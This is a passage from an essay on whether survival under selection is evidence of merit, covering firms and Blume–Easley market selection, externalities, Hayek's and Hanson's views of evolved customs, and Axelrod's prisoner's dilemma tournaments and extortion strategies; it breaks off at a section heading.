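Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that this works only if firms' conduct is stable and copied. A grocer might set her prices by guesswork and happen to find the most profitable ones. She earns enough to open a second shop, but if she guesses again the next year, neither shop has any advantage. Good pricing spreads only if she keeps it up and others copy it faithfully, as with careful lending.

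The second part of Winter's objection concerns prices. When successful firms expand, they change the conditions that made them successful. Suppose that fuel is cheap and that haulage companies with big lorries, which use a lot of it, earn the most. As these companies grow, they use more fuel and its price rises, until companies with small lorries earn more. Winter and Richard Nelson warned in 1982 that such market changes may change how business rules rank by profit. In a model with fixed prices and a technology open to every firm, they found that profit maximisers come to dominate because their reinvested earnings grow fastest. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reports that when prices can move, only profit maximisers persist in any steady state, but the economy may never reach one, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

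They also describe a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) in which maximising profit eventually leads to bankruptcy. Owners who want the largest expected stream of dividends, with later payments counting for less, will take money out once the firm's reserves reach a certain level. Because the reserves never exceed that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt the firm. A firm that keeps its earnings has some chance of lasting forever, so after enough time nearly all the survivors may be firms of this kind, even though they served their owners worse than the firms that failed.

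Friedman's argument is strongest where conditions change slowly and rivals can see and copy what works. It probably applies better to supermarket chains than to a new industry in which each firm faces a different problem every year.

### Which traders survive

Financial markets allow a sharper test, because a trader's beliefs can be true or false whether or not anyone profits from them. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that better forecasters would grow richer, so their forecasts would influence prices more and prices would become more accurate. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when this is correct.

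Their result needs two main conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning that traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible outcome. Total wealth must also be bounded, so that the amount available to consume never grows past some ceiling or shrinks towards nothing. Under these conditions, long-run survival depends only on how accurate a trader's beliefs are and how patient the trader is, not on attitudes to risk. If traders are equally patient and at least one has correct beliefs, those whose beliefs stay wrong end up with a share of consumption that shrinks towards zero. The proof doesn't require the traders to be human, so it would also cover AI agents that met the same conditions.

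*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives an example of how this happens, simplified here. A coin lands heads 60% of the time. One trader believes this and the other thinks the coin is fair. Both have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. Each saves a fixed share of her wealth every round and divides it between bets on heads and tails according to her beliefs.

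Say that each has £100 to invest. The accurate trader puts £60 on heads and £40 on tails, while the mistaken one puts £50 on each. If the coin lands heads, the whole £200 goes to the holders of the £110 on heads in proportion to their stakes. The accurate trader gets about £109 and the mistaken one £91, a ratio of 1.2. If it lands tails, they get about £89 and £111, a ratio of 0.8. In every later round the ratio of their wealth is likewise multiplied by 1.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails, so the expected change in its logarithm is

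0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

Over 200 rounds this adds up to about 4.03, a ratio of about 56 to 1, which is the result when exactly 120 tosses land heads. Luck still matters, because the mistaken trader is ahead if 110 or fewer of the 200 tosses land heads, which happens about 9% of the time. After 1,000 rounds her chance of being ahead is below one in a thousand.

The price moves as Cootner expected. A claim that pays £1 on heads costs 55p at the start, the average of the two beliefs, and 59.8p when the wealth ratio reaches 56 to 1. The wealth ratio also matches the odds that a statistician would reach by Bayes' rule after starting undecided between the two beliefs. In this market, lasting wealth is therefore evidence of accurate belief, which is good by an independent standard.

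Survival is evidence only about the beliefs that some trader already holds. If the true chance of heads is 60% but no trader believes this, the price moves towards the belief closest to the truth. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that this can make prices worse, because opposite errors no longer average out once the most accurate trader dominates the market. Suppose that one trader puts the chance of heads at 50% and another at 68%. With equal wealth, they set a price of 59p for a bet that pays £1 on heads, close to the correct 60p. By the measure that decides survival, 68% is slightly closer to the truth than 50%, so the second trader eventually holds almost all the wealth and the price rises to 68p.

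### When the mistaken trader wins

A more patient trader can outlast one with more accurate beliefs. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to the next round's satisfaction compared with this one's. A trader with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95 saves 95% of her wealth each round and spends 5%. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy into a "survival index", the logarithm of the discount factor minus a penalty for wrong beliefs. Only traders with the highest index survive.

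The penalty for thinking the coin fair is the 0.020 from the calculation above. If the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the mistaken one has 0.98, their scores are:

| | Logarithm of discount factor | Penalty for wrong beliefs | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate trader, 0.95** | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| **Mistaken trader, 0.98** | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.040 |

The mistaken trader gains about 0.011 a round, so after 200 rounds she would typically be ahead by about 9 to 1. In the long run the price of the claim on heads falls to 50p and stays wrong.

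The accurate trader preferred to spend more of her money early, and she did, so she hasn't suffered an injustice or made a mistake. In the economies that Blume and Easley study, trade leads to an outcome in which nobody could be made better off, by their own beliefs and preferences, without making someone else worse off. Yet most traders may end up with nothing. Survival therefore cannot measure how well a trader's life went, even in a market that works perfectly.

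Accurate traders can also lose when markets are incomplete, even if everyone is equally patient. Blume and Easley construct a case in which two people save by buying the same asset, which doubles their money each period. One of them knows this, but the other always expects it to triple their money, so he saves more. The accurate saver would like to bet against him, but no asset lets her do so. By the tenth period she holds about 2.5% of their combined wealth, and her share keeps falling. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but real markets have similar gaps. For example, someone who thinks the houses on one street are overpriced has no easy way to bet against them.

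If total wealth can grow without limit, tastes also affect which traders survive. As everyone gets richer, an extra pound loses its value more slowly for some people than for others. Those people have more reason to save for the richer future, and they can outlast traders with better beliefs.

### Profit at other people's expense

A firm that forecasts well and makes money may still do more harm than good. Suppose a roll of cloth costs £10 to dye and customers would pay up to £14 for it. Treating the waste adds £2 to the cost. If the dye works dumps the waste in the river instead, people who fish downstream lose £5 per roll.

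A firm that dumps its waste can sell a roll of cloth for £11. A competitor that treats its waste can't charge less than £12, so it loses its customers and closes. But the dumped waste harms fishers, and once their losses are included, each roll from the surviving firm costs £15 and is worth at most £14. The closed firm's rolls cost £12, so it was the one that left people better off. Customers also can't bid more than they have, so a company selling cosmetic surgery to the rich may thrive while one selling malaria drugs to the poor can't cover its costs.

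Competition can also be negative-sum, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and leave the competitors themselves worse off. The economist Robert Frank illustrated this with bull elk in *The Darwin Economy* (2011). Bulls with broad antlers tend to win fights over mates, so broad antlers spread. But a bull's rivals inherit them too, and antlers more than a metre across make it harder to escape from wolves among trees. If all antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win and all would be safer. But no bull gains by being the only one with small antlers, so selection keeps them large.

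Frank argued that much human spending is "positional" in the same way, because its value depends on what other people spend. A job applicant who buys a better suit looks smarter only until the other applicants buy one. Parents work longer hours to afford a house near a good school, but half of all children must still go to schools in the bottom half. Some of the parents' money passes to whoever sells the house, but the evenings they give up are a real loss. The tailor profits because people want to get ahead of each other, so his profits are poor evidence that they ended up better off.

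It is hard to tell how much spending is positional, because a bigger house also gives children room to play and a good suit is also pleasant to wear. The elk example shows that such waste can last, but not how much of household spending it accounts for. Frank's remedy, a tax that rises steeply with how much a household spends, depends on positional spending being large, and his critics doubt that it is.

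### Rules that make profit track benefit

Defenders of markets can reasonably reply that law and property rules can make profit match benefit again. If the government charges the dye works £5 for dumping the waste from each roll, a roll costs £15 from the firm that dumps its waste and £12 from the firm that treats it, so the cleaner firm now survives. A legal right to clean water can have the same effect, because a dye works would rather spend £2 on treatment than pay £5 in compensation.

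Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the river would be clean whoever held the right. Even if the fishers had no right to clean water, they would pay the £2 themselves to avoid losing £5. But bargaining is expensive when thousands of people fish, and impossible when the people harmed have not been born yet.

Frank's examples have a similar remedy. One, borrowed from the economist Thomas Schelling, is about ice hockey players who played without helmets to gain a slight edge but favoured a rule requiring everyone to wear one. The rule left each player's chance of winning about the same and prevented some head injuries.

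Anyone who makes this reply concedes a great deal, because the same two dye works compete under both laws and a different one survives each time. An observer who knows which firm survived can tell little about whether it did good unless he also knows what the law made it pay for. The judgement that clean water matters, and that its loss costs £5 a roll, comes from whoever sets the charge, not from which firm survived.

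Competition is still useful once the rules are sound. The official who sets the charge need not know the cheapest way to clean the waste, because firms will try several methods and the costlier ones will tend to disappear. Survival is then fair evidence that a firm meets the standard cheaply, as long as firms cannot rewrite the standard. Profitable firms often try to rewrite it, as did the manufacturers whose tariffs Sumner attacked. Someone could still defend survival as the criterion by saying that good rules are the ones that have lasted, which is close to what the economist Friedrich Hayek believed about inherited customs.

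## Surviving customs: Hayek, Hanson and the trust placed in tradition

Hayek thought that inherited customs often contain knowledge that their followers could not put into words. For example, people in Mexico and Central America have boiled maize with lime or ash for thousands of years. The alkali frees the niacin in the grain, and a lack of niacin causes pellagra, a disease that brings rashes, dementia and death. Nobody knew this until the twentieth century. Farmers in Europe and the American South adopted the crop without the custom, and pellagra killed many thousands of poor people there. A reformer who had banned the practice because no cook could justify it would have done great harm.

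### How Hayek thought good rules spread

Hayek traced human values to instinct, deliberate design, and learned rules that nobody designed in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. He thought the undesigned rules mattered most. He first presented the argument in a lecture, *The Three Sources of Human Values*, at the London School of Economics in May 1978.

In Hayek's account, human instincts formed in bands of fifteen to forty people who shared what they had and defended their territory against outsiders. Then a few individuals broke the band's rules by bartering with strangers, claiming land as their own or lending money at interest, and their neighbours resented it. They acted for their own advantage and did not foresee the wider effects. But groups in which such practices took hold prospered and grew, perhaps more by attracting outsiders than by having more children. The new practices also let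 people use knowledge that no ruler could have collected. When the price of wheat rises, for example, a farmer plants more of it, even if she never learns who is short of bread.

Hayek, in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), concluded that anyone who understands this history will give established rules the benefit of the doubt and expect reformers to prove their case. But he accepted that people may examine and reject traditional rules one at a time. He also denied that whatever has evolved must be good, remarking that cockroaches have also survived a long time.

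Critics have nevertheless accused Hayek of holding that a custom's survival proves its worth. Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, defends him by noting that he denied this, and adds that biological evolution doesn't produce perfectly adapted organisms either. Whitman is right about Hayek's claim, which was a version of the evidential reading. But a presumption in favour of old rules is reasonable only if they usually work better than what reformers would replace them with, and that depends on how the old rules survived.

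### How a harmful custom can last

Suppose a hundred farmers in a village share an irrigation ditch. A day's digging costs a farmer £5 in effort and adds £10 to the village harvest, or 10p for each farmer. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a hundred players, since everyone gains if all dig, but any one farmer who stays at home saves £5 and loses only 10p. The custom of digging will last if villagers punish shirkers, or if lazy villages fail or copy diligent ones faster than shirking spreads inside the diligent ones.

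Hayek relied on competition between groups to favour the diligent villages. In *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* (1986), the economist Viktor Vanberg objected that Hayek had not shown how this works. Vanberg argued that Hayek had individuals adopting new practices because they themselves benefit, but the practices spreading because the group benefits, and nothing guarantees that the two coincide. The rule-breakers in Hayek's history show how they can differ. A moneylender who financed a mill and a trader who sold his neighbours into slavery both profited by ignoring the old solidarity, but only the moneylender enriched the village. Breeding experiments show that selection among groups can favour cooperation, but not that it shaped human customs.

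Some rules sustain themselves because each person has a reason to conform. A person who drives on the wrong side of the road or speaks a language nobody else knows mainly hurts himself. Hayek often listed language and money alongside honesty and respect for property. His account of how rules persist without a designer works best for language and money, because a thief can gain by breaking a rule that everyone else keeps.

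A rule can be terrible for everyone even when each person has reason to follow it. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, breaking the bones and often crippling the girls for life. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that parents who disliked the practice still kept it up because a daughter with natural feet might not find a husband. Around 1900, reformers formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had promised, daughters no longer needed bound feet to marry, and in many places the custom disappeared within a generation.

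A harmful custom can survive competition because groups compete with all their customs at once. Hayek could reply that societies without foot-binding should eventually have outcompeted China, but a country with good canals and a large army can prosper for centuries despite a cruel and useless custom, and its neighbours may copy that custom along with the canals. Unless many groups differ in just one custom, we can learn little from their success or failure about whether that custom helped.

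The anthropologist Manvir Singh offers another explanation of why customs last. In what he calls subjective selection, people keep practices that seem to them to serve their goals. His 2026 article uses the idea to explain why distant societies end up with similar customs, such as lullabies and healing rituals. A ritual can seem useful even if it isn't. If nineteen fevers in twenty pass without treatment, a healer who chants over every patient will appear to succeed 95% of the time. People don't have to be foolish to keep the chant for centuries, even if it cures no one.

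*Moral progress as a counter-attractor* (2026), one of 27 commentaries on Singh's article, accepts that his model explains why cultures converge but denies that it explains why people came to grant moral standing to more beings or gave up cruel punishments. It attributes those changes to empathy, to people overriding their habits on reflection, and to institutions that support both. Singh's model could cover them if people's goals include the welfare of strangers, but it doesn't explain how people came to have those goals, which would then be most of the explanation. A surviving custom would still be evidence of what people wanted, or at least of what the people with power wanted, as with foot-binding, where parents made the decision and small girls bore the pain.

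### What standard a custom has to meet

Hayek held that people can question any single rule, but only by asking whether it fits their other rules and helps maintain the kind of order those rules support. An opponent of slavery could still appeal to freedom and the ownership of one's own labour in a country that treated these as basic rights. But in a caste society whose rules all fitted together, the lowest caste would have nothing to appeal to. *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* describes this danger as a slide into relativism, in which a theorist who distrusts universal standards ends up accepting rules merely because tradition produced them.

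Hayek does not keep to this limit in his history. He wrote that state socialism took hold in Egypt under the eighteenth dynasty and lasted two thousand years, which he considered a period of stagnation. Judged by persistence, Egyptian socialism did far better than the open trading societies he admired. His answer was that powerful governments had interfered with cultural evolution. That may be true of Egypt, but governments have also enforced private property, as he insisted they should, so he needed some other way to tell good coercion from bad.

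To explain the benefits of the rules he favoured, Hayek usually pointed to the number of people they keep alive. In the 1978 lecture he said that they had allowed a huge growth of population, but that he was "not so certain" they had increased anyone's pleasure. Population growth is not an obvious measure even for an evolutionist. Alexander Carr-Saunders, whom Hayek credited with the earliest clear statement of the theory he knew of, had emphasised customs that *restrict* population. In *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek gave a better reason for caution, that abandoning property and trade would condemn much of humanity to poverty and death. If he was right about the consequences, that is a powerful argument, but it depends on poverty and death being bad and not on how long the rules have survived.

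James Buchanan, an economist who studied constitutions, shared Hayek's admiration for markets but not his trust in evolved rules. Reisman (2015) quotes his complaint that Hayek accepted evolution uncritically because he distrusted reform. Reform may be difficult, Buchanan wrote, but "this is no argument that its alternative is ideal". In *Hayek and the Forces of History*, his review of *The Fatal Conceit*, he argued that Hayek had blurred the difference between choosing rules and choosing results. A football league can change the offside rule without deciding who wins each match. Similarly, people can redesign the laws a market works within and still leave prices and incomes to the market.

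Hayek and Buchanan were closer than this exchange suggests. Just before the epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek proposed a new constitution and wrote that "government is of necessity the product of intellectual design". They disagreed mainly about how much a designer can foresee. *Buchanan, Hayek, and the Limits of Constitutional Ambitions* describes Buchanan's preferred standard as a choice that people make together under suitable conditions for agreement. Foot-binding would have failed that standard, at least if the girls had a vote. But the standard might not have preserved the custom of adding lime to maize, because people can agree unanimously to drop a custom whose purpose none of them knows.

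Hayek's presumption therefore deserves more weight when many separate groups kept a custom they were free to drop, especially if a mistake would be hard to reverse. It deserves much less when the people the custom burdened could neither refuse nor leave.

### Hanson's fear that culture has stopped adapting

Robin Hanson wanted to trust his culture for much the same reason as Hayek. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a post in which he says he would like to assume, as most people in history have, that his culture will serve him well simply because it exists. He then says he has lost this trust. In the 1990s Hanson had modelled competition among space colonists, but his worry about culture is that competition has become too weak.

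If ten of a thousand peasant societies stop storing grain, a famine ruins those ten and the other 990 carry on as before. If the thousand have merged into one society with one rule, everyone makes the mistake together and no neighbour is left to copy. Trade and food aid may then prevent famines, so that nothing corrects the mistake for a long time. Hanson thinks something like this has happened to shared values. Conquest, schooling and travel have reduced a vast number of local cultures to a few large ones, war and famine remove fewer of them than before, and people within them change their values faster than ever. He calls the result cultural drift. He worries less about business methods, because firms remain numerous and still fail.

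*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, which summarises a talk Hanson gave in 2024, lists as his first premise that evolution between species adapts living things more than evolution within species. This is a minority view. Biologists usually explain eyes and wings by selection among individuals of the same species. But Hanson's argument does not need this premise, because a society with no rivals to compare itself with will find its mistakes hard to spot however species evolve.

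Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates, which is well established. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that the world average had fallen from about five births per woman in 1950 to about 2.25, close to the 2.1 or so at which a population eventually stops growing. It expected world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Hanson sees the fall as a sign that the dominant culture is becoming less adaptive. He says the Amish and Mennonites, Christian groups with large families, double in number every twenty years, and he suggests that they may therefore replace the dominant culture in a few centuries.

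That figure is about right for the Amish. Researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimated that there were about 178,000 Amish in North America in 2000 and 401,000 in 2024, which implies a doubling time of 20 to 21 years. Mennonites as a whole grow more slowly, since many of them live much as their neighbours do, and only the stricter communities grow at anything like that rate. At one doubling every twenty years, 401,000 Amish would become eight billion after about 14.3 doublings, or 286 years. The arithmetic behind "a few centuries" is therefore correct, but the forecast is poor because it assumes that a people who prefer farms and small workshops would keep the same customs while growing twenty-thousandfold.

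The projection also depends on how many children stay in the community. Suppose a hundred adults raise three hundred children. If 85% stay, the next generation numbers 255, but if two-thirds leave, it numbers 100 and the community doesn't grow. Those who leave join the surrounding culture, so it can last with fewer births of its own. Hayek's suggestion that groups grow by attracting outsiders therefore counts against Hanson's emphasis on births.

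The meaning of "adaptive" can easily shift. Suppose a consulting firm expects its staff to work eighty hours a week. It wins clients and expands, and business schools teach its methods, so the custom of long hours spreads. Its employees have fewer children than their parents did. The custom is adaptive for the firm and successful as a custom, but maladaptive for the employees' genes. We can't say whether modern culture is maladaptive until we specify whether genes, customs or firms are supposed to persist. The term "drift" can also mislead. In genetics it means chance variation, but a custom of small families may spread because people who see it prefer it.

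*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a related objection. If the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, selection would be working as usual, so it is unclear from whose point of view anything would have gone wrong. Hanson says he wants people to look at culture from the outside, but the losses he mentions, such as less innovation and less liberty, are losses by the values of his own culture. The objection seems right, but people who care about liberty still have reason to take his warning seriously if the societies that protect it are shrinking.

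A return to stronger selection would do serious harm. In a post called "Directed Culture Trials", Hanson warns that civilisations may go on falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to adapt other than "mass death and fragmentation". Selection also does harm in the grain example, where the 990 surviving societies learned the value of storage from ten that starved.

### Neo Social Darwinism

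Hanson posted *Neo Social Darwinism* on 9 July 2024, three months after "Beware Cultural Drift", according to the index in *My Culture Posts*. It is the clearest statement of the instrumental reading. Suppose a scientist wants free inquiry to flourish three hundred years from now. She won't be there to defend it, so she has to support something that will last, such as a university, or something that will help produce such a thing later. Natural selection, including selection among customs, is the main explanation of which things last. Hanson concludes that the scientist should use it to plan, whatever her goal.

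The Shakers, an American Christian sect, show what can happen to people who ignore this advice. They practised celibacy, so they depended on converts and on children they took in. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. They also treated men and women as equals in religious authority and refused to fight in wars, and the sect's decline is no reason to think less of those ideals. But anyone who hoped that Shaker communities would carry the ideals forward needed a better plan for keeping the communities going.

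Hanson adds that the people most likely to promote someone's goals later are people like her, so a common way to advance those goals is to help such people multiply. This argument is less convincing. The opponents of slavery in Britain persuaded people who were unlike them rather than outbreeding slavery's defenders, and the cause outlived the movement.

Hanson replies to the charge that he commits the naturalistic fallacy by saying that it counts equally against any concrete claim about where moral value lies. This is a fair answer to Moore, whose open question applies to hedonism as much as to evolutionary ethics, but it gives no reason to value survival. The instrumental claim doesn't need such a reason, because the scientist already has her goal. Hanson goes further when he predicts that evolving well will come to seem "a lot like an ultimate end", since people are bad at telling powerful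 means from final goals. A miser makes this mistake when he starts out wanting money for what it can buy and comes to want it for its own sake. This explains how the confusion would arise but gives no reason to welcome it.

The same slide affects what Hanson says about atrocities. He argues that evolutionary thinking does not obviously favour war, racism or genocide, because aggressors invite retaliation and lose possible allies, and because keeping one's principles can be an advantage. But he admits, "I can't guarantee that it will never recommend such things." If selection is only a tool, someone committed to never taking part in genocide already has that guarantee, because no plan that includes genocide would serve her goals. Hanson anticipates this and answers that she may not always obey her principles, and that cultural evolution may outlast them. Both may be true, but they are predictions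 about what people will do, and she can accept them without changing her mind about what to do.

He also claims that treating morals as independent of evolution makes much less sense now that people understand how each culture's morals evolved. A reader commented on the post that cultures also learned physics by an evolutionary process, yet nobody infers that the facts of physics depend on evolution. How people came to hold a moral belief does not show whether it is true.

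The origin of a belief can still affect how far to trust it. Sailors who use a false chart hit rocks, so charts that have guided many ships safely are probably accurate. Moral beliefs often face no such test. A belief that slaves do not matter can make a slave-owning state richer and help it conquer its neighbours, and the belief then spreads whether or not it is true. Anyone who treats the survival of a moral belief as evidence for it has to explain why true moral beliefs would be more likely to survive than false ones.

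### Customs that succeed until they cause a disaster

Climate change is a hard case for both Hayek and Hanson, because the practices that cause it have been very successful. In *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*, Barrett and Armstrong (2023) criticise a tendency in theories of cultural evolution that they call Panglossian, after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that everything is for the best. Theorists with this tendency point out that people learned to live in the Arctic and in deserts, and infer that culture will adapt to a warmer planet too.

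Barrett and Armstrong reply that culture also produced the danger. Better farming fed more people, who then needed more food and had reason to clear more land and improve their methods again. Fossil fuels brought similar growth, and people now emit about 35 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. At each stage, the people who adopted the new method benefited from it. A country that gives up such a method on its own bears the full burden and gets a small part of the benefit, like a farmer who digs the ditch while his neighbours stay at home. Firms and states that cut back may also lose ground to economic competitors that don't.

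They also stress that a custom can be adaptive without helping anyone to live well. A man who avenges an insult may be safer than one who does not if his neighbours attack anyone who seems weak, but they would all be better off without the feud. Copying the majority usually helps, since it spares each person from testing every plant and tool. But when the surroundings change quickly, a whole group can keep copying a method that no longer works, and in models of such learning the group may die out.

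From this they conclude that governments need to plan changes to people's incentives. Their own evidence also gives some support to Hayek's doubts about planning, because some carbon offset schemes, which let polluters pay for cuts elsewhere, have issued credits for projects that did not reduce emissions at all. Planned incentives can therefore fail too, and people should test and correct them. But Hayek's alternative, in which groups try different customs and the successful ones spread, requires the damage from a bad custom to fall mainly on the group that keeps it. Carbon dioxide from any country warms all countries, including those with better customs.

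## Game tournaments, hens and bacteria: when selection helps or harms the group

Historians can seldom examine the customs and societies that lost. In a computer tournament or a breeding experiment, researchers know every competitor, can decide beforehand what counts as doing well, and can often repeat it. In some experiments selection made a group safer or richer, and in others it wiped the group out.

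### Axelrod's tournaments

When two people play the prisoner's dilemma once, each always scores more by defecting. If they expect to meet again, each can punish the other's defection later, so cooperating may score more. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated game and received fourteen, as he describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, in games of 200 moves. Each move earned the same points as in the one-round game described earlier (3 or 1 each, or 5 against 0), so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that never did would score 200 each.

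The simplest entry, tit for tat, won with an average of 504 points. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it. Tit for tat cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that are never the first to defect, at least until the last few moves. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

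The nice programs did well mainly because they scored about 600 each whenever they played each other. A program called Joss was meant to improve on tit for tat by defecting one time in ten after its opponent had cooperated. Against tit for tat, it first did this on the sixth move. Tit for tat retaliated on the seventh, Joss retaliated on the eighth, and they kept alternating defections. Joss made another unprovoked defection on the twenty-fifth move, after which both programs defected until the end. Joss won 241 to 236, but their combined score was less than half of what two cooperators would have got.

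Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent within a game, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It still came first because Axelrod ranked the programs by total points rather than games won, and a program could build a high total by cooperating with many opponents.

For a second tournament, Axelrod sent entrants his analysis of the first and received 62 programs from six countries. Players no longer knew when a game would end, so they could not plan to defect on the last move. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod had worked out that a more lenient program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. John Maynard Smith submitted it to the second, and it came twenty-fourth. Some entrants had expected leniency and written programs to exploit it. One of these, Tester, defects on the first move. If its opponent retaliates, it cooperates; otherwise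 it goes on to defect every other move. Tester came only forty-sixth, but it lowered the scores of the lenient programs. The lenient program that would have won the first tournament was mediocre in the second, under the same payoffs, because it faced different opponents.

### What happened when the exploiters ran out of victims

Axelrod then treated the second tournament as the first generation of a population. Each program's share of the next generation depended on its score in the current one, so successful programs became more common, both in the population and as opponents. By the fiftieth generation, the programs that had finished in the bottom third had almost disappeared.

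Harrington was the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice. It grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those died out, it had fewer programs to exploit and could not keep up with the nice programs that remained. By the thousandth generation it was extinct. Tit for tat had the largest share throughout and was still growing faster than any other program.

This is good but limited evidence for the evidential reading. The programs that lasted were those that earned high scores together, and total points measure welfare without referring to survival. But the simulation only changed the shares of programs that people had already written, so no new program could appear later and exploit the cooperative population that selection had produced.

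Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code for the entries working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won most of the rest. It behaves much like tit for tat but has ways to end a cycle of mutual retaliation. Tit for tat was therefore the most likely winner, but Axelrod might have got a different result by chance. Tit for tat also benefited from the mix of entries, since many entrants had read about its first victory and designed programs to cooperate with it.

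Knight and colleagues also entered the old programs in a tournament with 272 entrants. Programs trained by automated search took most of the top places, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. The new leaders cooperated with each other but apparently gained from exploiting weak programs. A single tournament cannot show whether they would keep their lead once the weak programs had gone, the point at which Harrington failed.

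### How likely another meeting has to be

Cooperation under tit for tat depends on the players expecting to meet again, and the payoffs determine how likely this has to be. Let *w* be the chance that another round follows the current one. When two tit-for-tat players meet, each expects a total of

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

A newcomer who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, a total of 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*). Multiplying both totals by 1 − *w* shows that the newcomer does no better than the tit-for-tat players if 3 is at least 5 − 4*w*, that is, if *w* is at least one half.

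A newcomer who alternates between defecting and cooperating is harder to resist. It gets 5, then 0 when tit for tat retaliates, then 5 again, and so on, for a total of

5 + 5*w*² + 5*w*⁴ + … = 5 / (1 − *w*²)

An alternator's score against tit for tat is no better than 3 / (1 − *w*) if 3(1 + *w*) is at least 5, so *w* must be at least two thirds. More complicated plans cannot do better than the best of constant cooperation, constant defection and alternation. Tit for tat remembers only the last move, so its opponent always faces either a program about to cooperate or one about to defect, and has no reason to treat the same situation differently at different times. The condition is therefore that the chance of another round is at least two thirds, which makes an average game at least three rounds long. At 60%, for example, tit-for-tat players expect 7.5 points from each other, a constant defector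 6.5 and an alternator about 7.8, so alternators spread.

Even above two thirds, tit for tat is not an evolutionarily stable strategy. Players who always cooperate score as well as tit-for-tat players when no one defects, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them and spread.

Constant defection can last too. Suppose the chance of another round is always 90%. In a population of defectors, each player earns 1 point a round, for an expected total of 10. A lone tit-for-tat player earns nothing in the first round and then defects like everyone else, for an expected total of 9, so it dies out. A population that earns 1 point a round can therefore resist a lone tit-for-tat player, just as one that earns 3 can resist a lone defector. Whether the two populations last doesn't show which is better.

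A small group of tit-for-tat players can still invade a population of defectors if its members meet each other often enough. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, two tit-for-tat players average 30 points each when they play each other. If a share *p* of their games are with each other, they average 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*), which exceeds the defectors' 10 once *p* is more than 1 in 21, or about 5%. Whether they meet that often depends on how the population mixes.

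### Mistakes

Tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting, as Joss and tit for tat did. Each then averages 2.5 points instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or start a run of mutual defection. If both players make mistakes at the same small rate, then over a long enough game the pair spends about a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations of moves. Each player then averages 2.25 points, the same as if both had chosen their moves by tossing coins. When mistakes are rarer, the pair takes longer to reach this average.

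When Knight and colleagues made 1% of moves in the second tournament go wrong, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program dropped to tenth place but still finished ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues note that the comparison is a little unfair, as many entrants would have allowed for mistakes if the rules had included them. Theorists later proposed more tolerant strategies. Generous tit for tat sometimes leaves a defection unpunished, and "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

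### Extortion

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that can exploit an opponent who is willing to learn. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, the strategies react only to the previous round, yet they force a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run scores. An extortioner can make sure, for instance, that its average score exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by three times as much as its opponent's does:

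extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1)

With Axelrod's payoffs, one strategy that does this cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only it cooperated, 7/26 after only the opponent cooperated, and 0 after both defected. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages about 3.73 points per round, while the opponent averages about 1.91. Always cooperating is the opponent's most profitable response. Always defecting would hold the extortioner to 1 point per round, but the opponent would also get only 1.

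An extortioner's success depends on who it meets. Two extortioners each demand three times the other's gain, which is possible only if both score 1. Tit for tat also holds an extortioner to 1. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* treats it as the limiting case of extortion, in which the two scores are equal. In a population of tit-for-tat players who score 3 with each other, a rare extortioner would therefore score far less than the others. When Knight and colleagues added a set of these score-fixing strategies to Axelrod's field, the strategies were scattered through the ranking, and the winner was a generous one.

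Extortion works better on people who can't expect the other side to change. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the volunteers knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that a reward for finishing ahead helped extortioners hold out against opponents who tried to punish them. Rewarding people for beating a rival, rather than for their own total, gives them a reason to accept a smaller total for both.

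### When the payoffs evolve too

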